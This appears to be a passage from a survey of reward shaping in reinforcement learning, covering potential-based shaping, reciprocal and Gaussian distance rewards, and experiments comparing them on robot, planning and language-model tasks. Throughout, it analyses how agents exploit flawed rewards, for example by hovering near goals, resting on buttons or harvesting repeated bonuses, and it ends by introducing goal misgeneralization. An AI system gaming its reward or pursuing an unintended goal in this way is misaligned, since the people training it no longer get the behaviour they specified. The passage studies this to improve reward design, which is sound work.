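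Such a reward can make an agent too cautious near the end of a task. Suppose a robot has a score of 0.9 and can either stop or attempt the last step. If success raises the score to 1 and failure permanently drops it to 0, attempting the step is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Under a reward for success alone, stopping earns nothing, so the robot should attempt the step if it has any chance of success.

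Tan and colleagues instead give a reward of 1 for success and add γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), using the progress score as the potential Φ. On three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this method and 41.3% without policy-invariant shaping. Robots trained without it reached states that were nearly good enough and stayed there.

They also compared shaping with sparse rewards. In ten simulated tasks, final success was almost the same, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with sparse rewards. But the shaped agents reached four-fifths of their final success rate in 395 practice episodes, compared with 560 for agents with sparse rewards, as one would expect if shaping changes how fast agents learn but not what they eventually learn. On eight real-world tasks the gap in success was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the two systems also used different training algorithms.

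*Event2Reward* (2026) uses the same formula for robots and sets the potential to zero at terminal states. If success gives a reward of 1 and progress was 0.95 just before it, the final step gives only 0.05, because the agent has already received most of the reward. *Grana* (2026) instead rewards a short sequence of actions with the discounted sum of plain progress differences, which brings back the integrated term.

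A potential can be wrong without changing the optimal policy, but a learned progress model can also introduce errors that shaping does not cancel. *ProgAgent* (2026) warns that progress models can give high scores to states that look familiar but that the agent has never explored. Robo-Dopamine also uses the progress score to detect success, treating the task as complete when the score reaches 0.95. If an unfinished task gets that score, the success reward is wrong, and the theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy for that incorrect reward.

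## Rewards that grow as the inverse of distance

Designers who want an agent to finish precisely often make the reward steeper near the goal. In *A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation Training* (2026), an agent steers a thin wire through blood vessels and gets a larger reward for progress near the target than for early progress, because progress near the target is harder. Researchers often call such rewards "inverse distance", but they use the phrase in two ways.

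Strictly, an inverse-distance reward uses a reciprocal, such as 1/d or 1/(1+d), and gets steeper near the goal. Sometimes "inverse" only means that the reward rises as the distance falls. *CRoSS* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, bases a reward on "the inverse of the Euclidean distance", but the formula is 1 − d. This is the negative distance plus a constant, so moving a given distance closer to the goal raises the reward by the same amount everywhere.

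The reciprocal 1/d grows without limit as the distance d approaches zero, so designers usually add a constant to the denominator or cap the result. *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Pitz, Röstel and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot hand a reward of λ/(θ+ε) for turning a cube, where θ is the remaining angle, λ is a weight and ε is a small constant that keeps the reward finite. *Rotating without Seeing* (2023) rewards fingertips for staying near an object with 0.1/(0.02+4d), capped at 1. The cap creates a small tolerance region, where any distance up to 0.02 earns the full reward.

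Exponential and Gaussian curves also rise towards the goal, but they fade much faster with distance:

| Score | Gain from 10 to 9 | Gain from 2 to 1 | Gain from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d | 0.011 | 0.5 | unlimited |
| 1/(1+d) | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Exponential, exp(−d) | 0.00008 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian, exp(−d²/2σ²), σ = 2 | 0.00004 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With a reward of 1/(1+d), moving from distance 1 to 0 increases the reward 55 times as much as moving from 10 to 9. The reward therefore changes little far from the goal, where an untrained agent most needs guidance. The Gaussian reward changes even less at long range, and it also flattens out close to the goal, so the agent gains less by reaching the goal exactly.

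These figures depend on the unit of distance. For a robot arm that works within half a metre of its target, 1/(1+d) with d in metres is almost a straight line. Moving from 10 centimetres to 9 gains 0.0083, and the last centimetre gains 0.0099. With d in centimetres, the same two moves gain 0.009 and 0.5. Designers can control the shape of the curve by using 1/(1+d/k) and choosing the length k.

Whether any of these curves changes the optimal policy depends mostly on how the designer pays the reward.

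### Paid at every step until the agent arrives

Suppose the agent earns 1/(1+d) at every step and the episode ends at the goal. Hovering at distance 1 earns 0.5 per step, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 if the episode has no time limit. The step onto the goal must earn more than 50, or the agent does better by staying at distance 1.

Going in immediately gives the highest return only if the arrival reward is above 50, whatever the time limit, because each step of delay earns 0.5 and reduces the value of arriving by 1%. With an arrival reward of 40, going in immediately beats hovering for all 100 steps, which is worth about 32, but an agent that knows how much time is left can get about 46 by hovering for 99 steps and arriving on the last one.

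*Reward function and initial values* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2006) gives the general rule for an agent that earns a constant reward r on every step that doesn't reach the goal. The reward for reaching the goal must exceed r/(1−γ); otherwise, the optimal policy avoids the goal.

A reward of 1/d per step makes hovering near the goal a worse problem, because the agent earns more the closer it hovers. If the episode ends within 0.05 of the goal, hovering just outside that distance earns almost 20 per step, for a discounted total of nearly 2,000 at γ = 0.99. If the episode ends only at the exact goal and the agent can get as close as it likes, no finite arrival reward is large enough to make arriving better than hovering.

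Rewards that are "inverse" only in the looser sense of falling as distance grows have the same flaw. In the *CRoSS* reaching task, a robot arm at distance d from the goal earns 1 − d per step, or 1 when it comes within 0.1 of the goal, which ends the episode. An arm that stays 0.2 from the goal for the maximum 30 steps collects 24 before discounting, while one that finishes immediately collects 1, so the reward, at least in theory, favours delaying the finish.

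One remedy is to keep the closeness reward small. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) tests planning algorithms on a frozen lake, a grid with slippery cells and holes. In some of the experiments, an agent m cells from the goal received 0.1/(1+m)³ per step, and reaching the goal earned 3. Next to the goal the reward is 0.0125 per step, so at γ = 0.99 hovering there would be worth only 1.25. But the paper's planner doesn't discount, so delaying a step doesn't reduce the total reward if the agent can still reach the goal within the planning horizon. The main reason to enter the goal early is then the chance of slipping.

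Another remedy is to give the reward at each location only once. The agents in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) moved through a network of street photographs and succeeded when they came within 100 metres of the goal. Extra rewards began at 200 metres and rose linearly to the full value of the goal reward. To keep agents from "harvesting" these rewards, the designers gave them only once per photograph location, and only when the agent was getting closer to the goal. A longer route could still earn slightly more, so the paper's results count only the reward for reaching the goal.

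A designer can also subtract a constant so that the reward is never positive. *An enhanced deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm for intelligent control* gives a robot arm a reward of 2·(exp(−0.99d) − 1), which is 0 at the goal and approaches −2 far away. The paper uses this range to make the other rewards easier to set, but the arm also loses reward when it hovers short of the goal.

The reciprocal version is 1/(1+d) − 1. Far from the goal it is close to −1 per step, so it works much like the minimum-time reward, but the penalty shrinks near the goal. Negative rewards can make crashing attractive, but at γ = 0.99 an agent that wanders forever loses less than 100 under this reward, so a crash penalty of 100 is always enough. With a reward of −d, the necessary penalty grows with the starting distance.

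### Paid at every step, with no end at the goal

If the episode continues after arrival, an agent at the goal earns 1 per step, more than it can earn anywhere else, so it should normally go there and stay, as it would under −d. This reward gives a stronger incentive to reach the goal exactly. Trajectory A stops at distance 1, and trajectory B reaches the goal on step 10. B's total overtakes A's on step 13 under 1/(1+d), but does not equal it until step 36 under the sum of distances.

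The curve can also change the agent's route. Suppose the agent starts 3 units from a goal behind a wall and has three ways to get there:

- Wide: it walks around the wall, at distances of 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- Middle: it circles at distance 3 for seven steps, then goes in through 2, 1 and 0.
- Close: it goes up to the wall and climbs slowly over it, at distance 2 for one step, distance 1 for nine steps, and then 0.

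Without discounting, the totals after 11 steps are:

| Route | Arrives on | Sum of distances | Sum of 1/(1+d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | step 9 | 30 | 4.96 |
| Middle | step 10 | 24 | 4.58 |
| Close | step 11 | 11 | 5.83 |

The minimum-time reward ranks the wide route first and the close route last, and the sum of distances reverses that order. The reciprocal of distance ranks the close route first and the middle route last. It gives a lot of credit for waiting right next to the goal but hardly distinguishes a distance of 3 from a distance of 6.

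With discounting, an agent in a dead end may do best to stay there. Under 1/(1+d), an agent at distance 1 earns 0.5 per step for as long as it stays. Suppose the only way to the goal requires n steps at distance 5. At γ = 0.99, the trip is worthwhile under 1/(1+d) if n is at most 91, but under −d only if n is at most 22. The reciprocal makes an optimal agent more willing to take detours because the reward far from the goal is only a little lower than the reward fairly near it, though an agent that has never completed the detour still has to find it.

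### Paid as a difference

If the designer uses 1/(1+d) as the potential in potential-based shaping, the optimal policy doesn't change, but the curve still affects when the agent receives the shaping rewards.

If the episode ends at the goal, the potential there must be zero. The last step, from distance 1, then earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the agent is penalized for arriving. Using 1/(1+d) − 1 as the potential avoids this because it is already zero at the goal, so the last step earns 0.5. But at γ = 0.99, a step away from the goal, from distance 10 to 11, earns about 0.0016. The potential changes so little at that distance that the small shaping reward for standing still outweighs the loss from retreating. Neither problem affects an optimal agent, but either could mislead a learning agent for a while.

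The designer must apply the curve to each distance before subtracting. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) instead describes "relative credit", which applies a function to the change in distance. Unless that function is a straight line through zero, the rewards may not cancel when the agent moves away and comes back.

A reciprocal of distance can cause the same problem when it multiplies progress. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation* (2022), the agent is a robot made of many small units. Within a radius D of the goal, its reward is the distance covered in the right direction multiplied by D/d, where d is the new distance. According to the paper, this helps the model converge as the robot makes its final approach.

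With D = 3, moving from 2 to 1 earns 3 and moving back loses only 1.5, so each round trip earns 1.5. A round trip between 2 and 1.9 earns only 0.008, so a slow robot, which takes short steps, may gain too little from going back and forth for it to matter. A safer reward with a similar shape is D times the fall in the logarithm of the distance. Moving from 2 to 1 then earns 2.08, and moving back loses the same amount.

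### Paid once, on the final distance

When the results of an agent's actions are certain and it earns a single reward at the end of a fixed-length episode, the rewards −d, −d² and 1/(1+d) all have the same optimal policies. Under all three, ending at distance 1 earns more than ending at distance 2, and the optimal policies depend only on how the reward orders the final distances.

The shape of the curve matters again if the agent chooses when to stop and its reward is discounted. At γ = 0.9, an agent at distance 10 earns 0.09 under 1/(1+d) by stopping immediately and 0.35 by walking to the goal first. From a distance of 34 or more, it earns more by stopping immediately.

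*FindView* (2023) uses a reciprocal reward. An agent looks around to match its view to a target image, and when it stops, it earns α/(error+β) for constants α and β. It loses α if it never stops, and 0.01 for every step it takes. The paper reports that large rewards for success made training unstable. This is a risk with any reciprocal reward that has a small constant in its denominator.

Uncertain outcomes make the curve matter even when the agent cannot choose when to stop. Suppose it can either end at distance 2 for certain or take an even chance of ending at 0 or 4. The average distance is 2 in both cases:

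| Final reward | Certain distance of 2 | Even chance of 0 or 4 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −2 | −2 | equal |
| −d² | −4 | −8 | certain |
| 1/(1+d) | 0.33 | 0.6 | gamble |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | gamble |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 0.61 | 0.57 | certain |

A penalty on squared distance weights large misses heavily, so it favours the safe option. A reward of 1/d favours risk, because a perfect hit gains more than a bad miss loses. This is true at every distance, since the reward curve keeps getting steeper towards the goal. The gambles it encourages can be extreme. For example, a 5% chance of ending at distance 0.01 and a 95% chance of ending at 10 gives an average reward of 5.1, while ending at 0.5 for certain gives only 2. Rewards given at every step create the same preferences.

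A Gaussian reward favours gambles when all the outcomes are farther than σ from the goal and caution when they are all closer. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) uses this property to guide exploration. Its method, PILCO, learns a model of how a robot moves, including how uncertain the predictions are, and uses a cost of 1 minus a Gaussian. Far from the target, an uncertain prediction has a lower expected cost than a precise one because some of its probability lies near the target. The policy therefore explores regions where the model is uncertain, and the new data improves the model. Near the target, precise predictions have the lower expected cost, so the policy stops exploring.

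The paper contrasts this with a squared cost, which concentrates on the worst predicted deviation and guides learning less well early in training, when all predictions are vague. The exploration depends on PILCO's estimates of its own uncertainty, so an agent without such estimates would not explore this way just by using the same curve.

### Experiments with reciprocal and Gaussian rewards

Few experiments with reciprocal rewards isolate the reward's effect. Massas and Indelman gave the same reward to all the planners they compared, so their results don't show how the choice of reward affected performance. Pitz and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect, because they changed the reward partway through training. Their robot hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation while pointing downwards. After training with the reciprocal reward, it succeeded in 68% of simulated tests. They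 then switched to a reward for each step's reduction in the angle, with a cap on the gain per step, and the success rate rose to 99%.

The improvement can't be credited to the new reward alone, because the second stage continued training the same network and the researchers also smoothed the hand's movements. They preferred the new reward because its total is easier to interpret and because the cap keeps the agent from seeking high rewards in a few favourable conditions. They hoped to drop the reciprocal completely in future.

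Matignon and colleagues provide better evidence, although for Gaussian rewards. They trained a Q-learning agent in a 20-by-20 maze with γ = 0.9, where its moves often went astray. With a reward of −d², it learned at first and then began to get stuck in dead ends near the goal, which they call "unlearning". They then tried a reward of

10·exp(−d²/2σ²)

at every step. With σ = 3.5, the reward was noticeable up to about ten steps from the goal, and unlearning set in after about 80 trials. With σ = 2, it reached only about six steps. The agent learned faster and did not unlearn. These results are averages over 20 runs.

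Each trial ended at the goal, so the agent should have had a reason to stay near the goal without entering it. With σ = 2, staying at distance 1 is worth about 88, while arriving earns 10. The agent probably went in because its Q-values all started at 100. If the algorithm never updated the value of the goal, arriving was worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, which is more than staying at distance 1.

On that assumption, some of the unlearning may have been the agent correctly learning from a bad reward. In a dead end at distance 3, the agent earns 6.9 per step with the wide curve (σ = 3.5) and 3.2 with the narrow one (σ = 2). If it earns nothing on the way round to the goal, the trip is worthwhile only if it takes at most 4 steps with the wide curve, or 11 with the narrow one. A well-trained agent would then stay in many of the dead ends that the wide curve covers.

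Matignon and colleagues got clearer results when they used the Gaussian to set the initial Q-values and rewarded only arrival at the goal. The agent learned much faster and had no trouble with dead ends, even though the distance ignored the walls. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as using the Gaussian as a shaping potential. Experience corrected the misleading initial values, but it would not have removed a misleading reward given at every step.

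They also tested the method on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one swing, comparing six combinations of rewards and initial values over ten runs each. A Gaussian reward with high initial values learned about as quickly as a plain reward for being within 45 degrees of upright, if the plain reward's initial values were slightly optimistic. The fastest combination used a Gaussian for both the reward and the initial values. After 10,000 trials, agents trained with any of the six kept the pendulum up for about 14 of the 20 seconds, so the choice mainly affected how quickly they learned.

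## Experiments that compare distance rewards on the same tasks

Researchers have compared many of these rewards on the same tasks. In some experiments, a distance reward let the agent succeed at a task it otherwise failed. In others it made little difference, and in a few it kept the agent from learning the task.

### Distance and a bonus for finishing

Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The reward at each step was

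w_bonus·bonus − w_distance·f(d) − w_effort·effort

where the bonus is 1 when the arm reaches a goal state and 0 otherwise, and the weights w set the size of each term. For f(d) they used the plain distance d, its square d² or the exponential curve (1 − e^(−10d))/10. Some agents had no effort term. The others had one of four, which all penalised muscle activation and in some cases jerky movement, joint acceleration or changes in torque as well.

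In the button-pressing task, a display showed one of four colours and the arm had four seconds to press the matching button. In the pointing task, the fingertip had to stay inside a sphere for half a second. In the tracking task, it had to follow a moving sphere for ten seconds. Without an effort term, the results were:

| Reward | Button pressing | Pointing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | below 25% success; mostly presses one button | below 25% success; reaches only targets near the arm's starting position | follows accurately |
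| Distance only | below 25% success; touches the right button from the side | below 25% success; hovers at the sphere's edge | stays close but trembles |
| Both | nearly perfect | at least 90% success | stays close but sometimes slips outside |

An agent with only the distance term gains nothing by completing a trial. Touching the right button already brings the distance close to zero, and pressing it only brings up the next colour, usually on a button farther away. With discounting, the agent gets a slightly higher return by resting its finger on the button until the trial times out. Completing a pointing trial also replaces the target, which may be why those agents hovered at the edge.

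The bonus fixed this over a wide range of weights. In tests with the exponential distance and no effort term, agents pressed the right button every time at any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100, but a weight of 0.25 was too small. Very large bonuses slowed training, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

Tracking is different because the agent earns the bonus at every step its fingertip is inside the sphere and has no trial to complete. Selder and colleagues suggest that this repeated bonus guides the agent much as a distance term does. The moving sphere may also cross the fingertip's path by chance and give an untrained agent its first rewards. The researchers trained the bonus-only agent once, but they also trained four agents with a bonus and an effort term but no distance term. Three of these tracked the sphere closely, and the fourth never moved. When the reward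 included distance, tracking was worse with a bonus weight of 8 than with no bonus.

The choice of distance curve mattered more when effort was penalised. With plain distance and a bonus, agents pressed the right button in at least 96% of trials under all four effort penalties. With the exponential curve, they did much worse when the penalty included joint acceleration or changes in torque. Under this curve, covering the last centimetre earns about 130 times as much reward as moving from 50 centimetres to 49, so a small effort penalty can outweigh the reward for starting to move.

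Squared distance, by contrast, is weak close to the target. In pointing tasks, agents trained with squared distance and an effort penalty but no bonus tended to stop short of the target. In button pressing, agents trained with squared distance and a bonus succeeded but took considerably longer than the others.

Selder and colleagues then tested the combination of distance and bonus on two new tasks. In a typing task, agents with both terms got 10% of characters wrong or less, while agents with either term alone got more than 75% wrong. In the other task, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car, and the reward included the finger's distance to the joystick and the car's distance to the parking space. Agents with both distances and a bonus always succeeded, agents without the bonus succeeded 40% of the time, and agents with only the bonus never succeeded.

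### The minimum-time reward

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can do better without a distance term. A simulated two-joint arm had to bring its fingertip to a target on a plane, with a large target in the easy version and a small one in the hard version. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions, and trained 30 agents with each of three rewards:

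| Reward | Per step outside the target | Per step inside the target | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −d | 1 | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0 | 1 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | −1 until the fingertip stops | when the fingertip stops inside the target |

Agents learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave the most variable learning curves. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as quickly in the easy version and twice as quickly in the hard one. They also stayed there longer. When Vasan and colleagues scored all the agents by the distance reward, the minimum-time agents still matched the distance-trained agents in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

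The distance-trained agents had therefore not found the best policy for their own reward, since arriving sooner would have raised their return. The data they learned from may be one reason. If an agent takes 50 steps to reach the target, it spends the other 950 steps of the episode sitting there. SAC kept only the latest 100,000 steps in memory, enough for 100 such episodes. Minimum-time episodes end on arrival, so the same memory could hold 2,000 approaches of that length.

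The minimum-time agents also had to learn to stop, because their episodes continued until the fingertip was almost still. The other agents had trouble stopping when Vasan and colleagues tested them under this rule. The rule removes the incentive to lunge at the goal, as Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' humanoid did, but it means the agents differed in more than their reward formulas.

The advantage was smaller on two real robot arms, where minimum-time agents were only marginally faster. The guiding reward there depended on how much of the camera image the target filled and how close it was to the center.

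### How often an untrained agent reaches the goal

At γ = 0.99, the estimated return of an agent with a minimum-time reward approaches −100 in every state until the agent first reaches the goal. The agent can then learn that a state ten steps from the goal is worth about −9.6, and prefer actions that lead to that state.

Vasan and colleagues counted how often a random policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps. This goal-hit rate predicted how well agents later learned. For their real robots, they aimed for at least 10 hits. At 10 hits, the 100,000 steps in memory would include about 50 successes. SAC trains on random batches of 256 of these steps, so about one batch in eight would include a success.

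A designer can raise the hit rate by changing the time limit. When an attempt times out, Vasan and colleagues move the arm to a new starting position but keep the target and continue the same episode. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, each reset gives −20, and the limit is 100 steps. An agent that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385. Because penalties accumulate across resets, changing the limit affects how the agent explores but not what counts as success.

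Long attempts give the agent more time to find the goal, but they can leave it stuck in an unhelpful position. For a Franka robot arm, random actions hit the goal an average of 13 times with a limit of 150 steps per attempt and 8 times with a limit of 750. With suitable limits, agents on four real robots learned to reach targets using camera images and a reward of −1 per step. Each needed between 1 and 4.5 hours of robot experience.

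The goal-hit rate probably also explains why rewarding contact alone was enough for Vasan's agents but not for Selder's pointing agents. A two-joint arm moving at random sweeps across much of the plane that contains its target. Random signals to 26 muscles are much less likely to put a fingertip inside a sphere and hold it there for half a second. With only the bonus, Selder's agents learned to reach the nearby targets, which they were most likely to hit by chance.

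### Earlier tests with robot arms and hands

The simple distance rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried in 2017 failed on all three of their robot-arm tasks, with and without hindsight relabelling. They had replaced the success reward with

λ·(old distance)^p − (new distance)^p

where the distances are from the object to its target before and after each step. With λ = 0 this is an integrated reward, and with λ = 1 it is a progress reward. They trained agents with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate returns. The negative squared distance did best of the versions they tried. Rescaling or capping the distances didn't help, and neither did a further reward for moving the gripper towards the object.

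Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the reward did not match the test for success, which was whether the object ended within 7 centimetres of its target, or 20 for sliding. The other is that distance rewards penalise clumsy attempts. If a box is 10 centimetres from its target and the agent pushes it 5 centimetres in a random direction, the average distance rises to about 10.6, and the average squared distance rises from 100 to 125. An agent that cannot yet aim gets the most reward by leaving the box alone, and some agents learned to do this. A reward for success alone would not penalise such a push unless the box was already at its target.

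A reviewer of the paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues pointed out that the shaping was not potential-based. The distance rewards also replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using simple distance rewards on these tasks, but it doesn't test the method proposed by Ng and colleagues.

In 2018, Plappert and colleagues, including several members of the same team, reported better results with distance rewards than in 2017, on similar tasks. They trained DDPG with and without relabelling, using five random seeds for each setting. Without relabelling, agents usually learned more easily from distance rewards than from success rewards, though on the robot-hand tasks they often failed with both. With relabelling, agents learned from both kinds of reward but did better with success rewards. The pick-and-place task and the training setup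 had changed since 2017, so it is unclear why distance rewards now worked.

Relabelling already supplies successes to learn from, which removes one of the main advantages of a distance reward. Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons why success rewards work better with relabelling. The network that estimates returns only has to distinguish success from failure, instead of predicting a complicated function of position and rotation. Distance rewards also favour the most direct approach, whereas a robot hand may do better to grip an object firmly before turning it.

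The need for a detour was probably the problem in an experiment from *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017). A simulated arm had to slide a ring to the bottom of a peg or put a key into a lock. The key had to go in at the correct angle, turn 90 degrees, move forward and turn back. The researchers trained the agents with trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO, and rewarded only success.

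When episodes began at random positions within about 40 centimetres of the goal, agents succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starting positions very close to the goal. Florensa and colleagues instead started the first episodes near the goal and later ones farther away, choosing positions from which the agent sometimes succeeded. Agents trained this way learned to succeed from many distant positions.

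In tests with five random seeds, adding a distance penalty to this method hardly affected performance on the ring task but made it considerably worse on the key task. Florensa and colleagues explain that an agent near the goal doesn't need the distance as a guide, while one farther away can follow it into a local optimum. The first turn of the key, for example, takes it away from its final angle. The ring task has a similar local optimum, since an agent can reduce the distance by putting the ring down beside the peg. Starting near the goal may have taught the agents to avoid this before the distance penalty could lead them to it.

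### The same closeness score, paid in two ways

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a given speed and turn at a given rate. They added scores for keeping the body upright, keeping the legs aligned and staying near a target height of 0.6 metres. The height score, for example, was

exp(−(height − 0.6)²/σ)

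where σ sets how quickly the score falls away from the target. One group of agents received the scores directly at each step. Another received the change in each score, as in potential-based shaping, and a third received neither. Jeon and colleagues trained each group ten times with PPO and compared them on the original reward, without the added scores.

All three groups learned to run. Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher final rewards and slightly faster learning, but its clearest benefits were consistency and easier tuning. Its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct scores and 2.0 for no added scores. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each score from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, which affected the potential-based agents much less than the agents given direct scores. When the direct scores had large weights, agents pursued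 them at the expense of running well. This happened especially with the score for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

The robots that received the height score directly ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. Those with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 metres. They had less incentive to hold the target height because shaping rewarded them for moving towards it but not for staying there.

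Without shaping, the robots ran with their legs turned inwards and often failed during fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potential-based shaping changed which gait the robots learned, even though in theory it doesn't change which gait is best.

Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because they found training more stable without it, so the shaping was not exactly potential-based. With γ = 0.99 in the return, this omission adds an integrated term equal to 1% of each score at every step. The direct version gave height twice the weight, so its reward for holding the target height was about 200 times as strong as this added term.

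### Planning problems, robots and language models in 2026

Recent comparisons include tasks where the distance to the goal is not a physical length. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, studied problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as stacking blocks and making deliveries. The distance is in effect the number of sub-goals still to complete. They compared eight rewards using the same PPO setup, plus a method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. Each had three runs per problem. Averaged over nine types of problem, five of the rewards gave these results:

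| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sub-goals complete at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in completed sub-goals at each step | 39.5% |
| Sub-goals complete at the end, with potential-based shaping | 41.6% |
| Only increases beyond the best total so far | 32.6% |
| Change relative to the number already complete | 28.1% |

The first two are a terminal reward and a progress reward, so they should perform similarly. For potential-based shaping, Shuhailo and colleagues used an estimate of the remaining cost. Shaping raised the success rate on block-stacking problems from 62.9% to 70.2%, but lowered it on ferry problems from 7.4% to 5.5%. It also often led to much longer solutions. The longer solutions are compatible with the shaping theorem, since a reward for the final number of sub-goals does not favour short solutions without discounting.

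Rewarding only new records did particularly badly on transport problems, solving 31%, compared with 71% for the first two rewards. Records worked better in the Mountain Car experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, which used them as a potential, perhaps because climbing higher makes the rest of the problem easier, while completing one more sub-goal does not always do so.

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score a robot's progress from 0 to 1. The training data covered about 27,000 successful and failed attempts, with failures such as collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. They then trained existing robot policies further, adding the score to the success reward. In simulation with PPO, results with the combined reward were similar to or better than those with the success reward alone.

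Fang and colleagues tested each policy on a real robot only ten times per task. With the added score, successes rose from six to eight in stacking cups and from four to seven in putting a ball in a basket. Over both tasks, that is 15 successes out of 20 with the score and 10 out of 20 without it. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

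They also rewarded progress differently in the two settings. In simulation, the agent received a small fraction of its progress score after every five actions, up to a total of 1 per episode. Success earned another 1, so hovering near the goal without finishing could not earn more than finishing promptly. However, if success ends the episode, an agent could still gain by waiting near the goal and finishing late. On the real robot, each step before success earned the progress score minus 1, which is never positive, so waiting could not increase the total.

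*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared graded and success-only rewards for language models that plan trips. The models search for flights, hotels and other information, then write a plan that must pass checks on matters such as the budget. All the rewards depend only on the finished plan, so those that give partial credit resemble a graded terminal reward. The success-only reward, which requires passing every check, is a threshold reward.

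They first trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on successful examples. They then used group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same request and reinforces the better ones. The success rates on 1,000 test requests were:

| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Partial credit for each check | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
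| Credit for complete groups of checks | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Partial credit first, then success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from a reward that shifts gradually from partial credit to credit for success only, while the largest model does best with partial credit throughout. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because with 1,000 test requests, chance alone can produce differences of two or three percentage points, and separate training runs would add more variation. Training with any of the rewards improved the models far more than switching between rewards did.

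Success-only rewards could work here because the models already succeeded often enough to learn from this signal. Each model made a group of eight attempts per request. If every request were equally hard, 44% of groups would contain at least one success at a 6.9% success rate, and 83% would at a 19.7% rate. Before the initial training on examples, the models succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, so more than 99% of groups would have contained no success.

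The reward that worked best for planning trips did not work best for other tasks. Wu and colleagues also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, using a search engine for Wikipedia. The largest model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning, 36.7% after training with partial credit, and 42.9% after training with credit for complete groups of checks.

### Why the results disagree

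A distance reward helps most when the agent has no other way to find the goal. Hindsight relabelling, starting near the goal, adjusting time limits and training on successful examples all give an agent more successes to learn from. In experiments that used these methods, success-only or minimum-time rewards usually did about as well as distance rewards, or better. Selder's agents used none of these methods, and those trained without a distance term learned only the easiest buttons and targets.

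The distance also has to fall along most of the route. An agent moving a fingertip through open space can keep reducing the distance until it reaches the goal. An agent can't do this when it has to turn a key away from its final angle first, and neither could the agents in the mazes of Trott and colleagues. Better exploration can get an agent past the stretches where the distance rises.

The rules for ending an episode or replacing the target can matter as much as the distance formula. In Selder's tasks, finishing replaced a nearby target with a farther one, so agents needed a bonus to finish. Vasan's minimum-time agents could stop the penalties only by reaching the target and coming to rest.

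Results also depend on what the researchers measured. Vasan's distance-trained agents appear to learn fastest but take longer to reach the target. Jeon's direct scores gave the closest match to the commanded speed but a lower total on the original reward. In the trip-planning study, the smallest model passed the largest share of individual checks when trained with partial credit, but two other rewards led to more plans that passed every check.

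## Whether distance rewards change the goals an agent carries into new situations

Two rewards with the same optimal policy can train agents that behave differently. The shaping theorem concerns optimal policies, and training often stops before an agent reaches one. Updating the agent's neural network for one state also changes what the agent does in others. If several policies tie for the highest return, as they do when only the final distance counts, the agent's early experience helps determine which one it learns.

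The gap can be wider in situations the agent never met in training. Suppose every training maze has its goal in the top right-hand corner. Going to the goal and going to the corner are then the same behaviour, and both earn the highest return. If someone moves the goal, the two behaviours differ, and training has favoured neither. Adding a distance reward doesn't help, because in the training mazes the distance to the goal always equals the distance to the corner.

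In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study agents that act competently in a new situation but pursue a different goal from the one their reward was meant to encourage. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly.

### Two views of what reward does

One way to predict a trained agent's behaviour is to work out which policy would maximise its reward. If several would, the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm determine which one the agent learns. On this view, exact potential-based shaping should make little difference to a well-trained agent, since it leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

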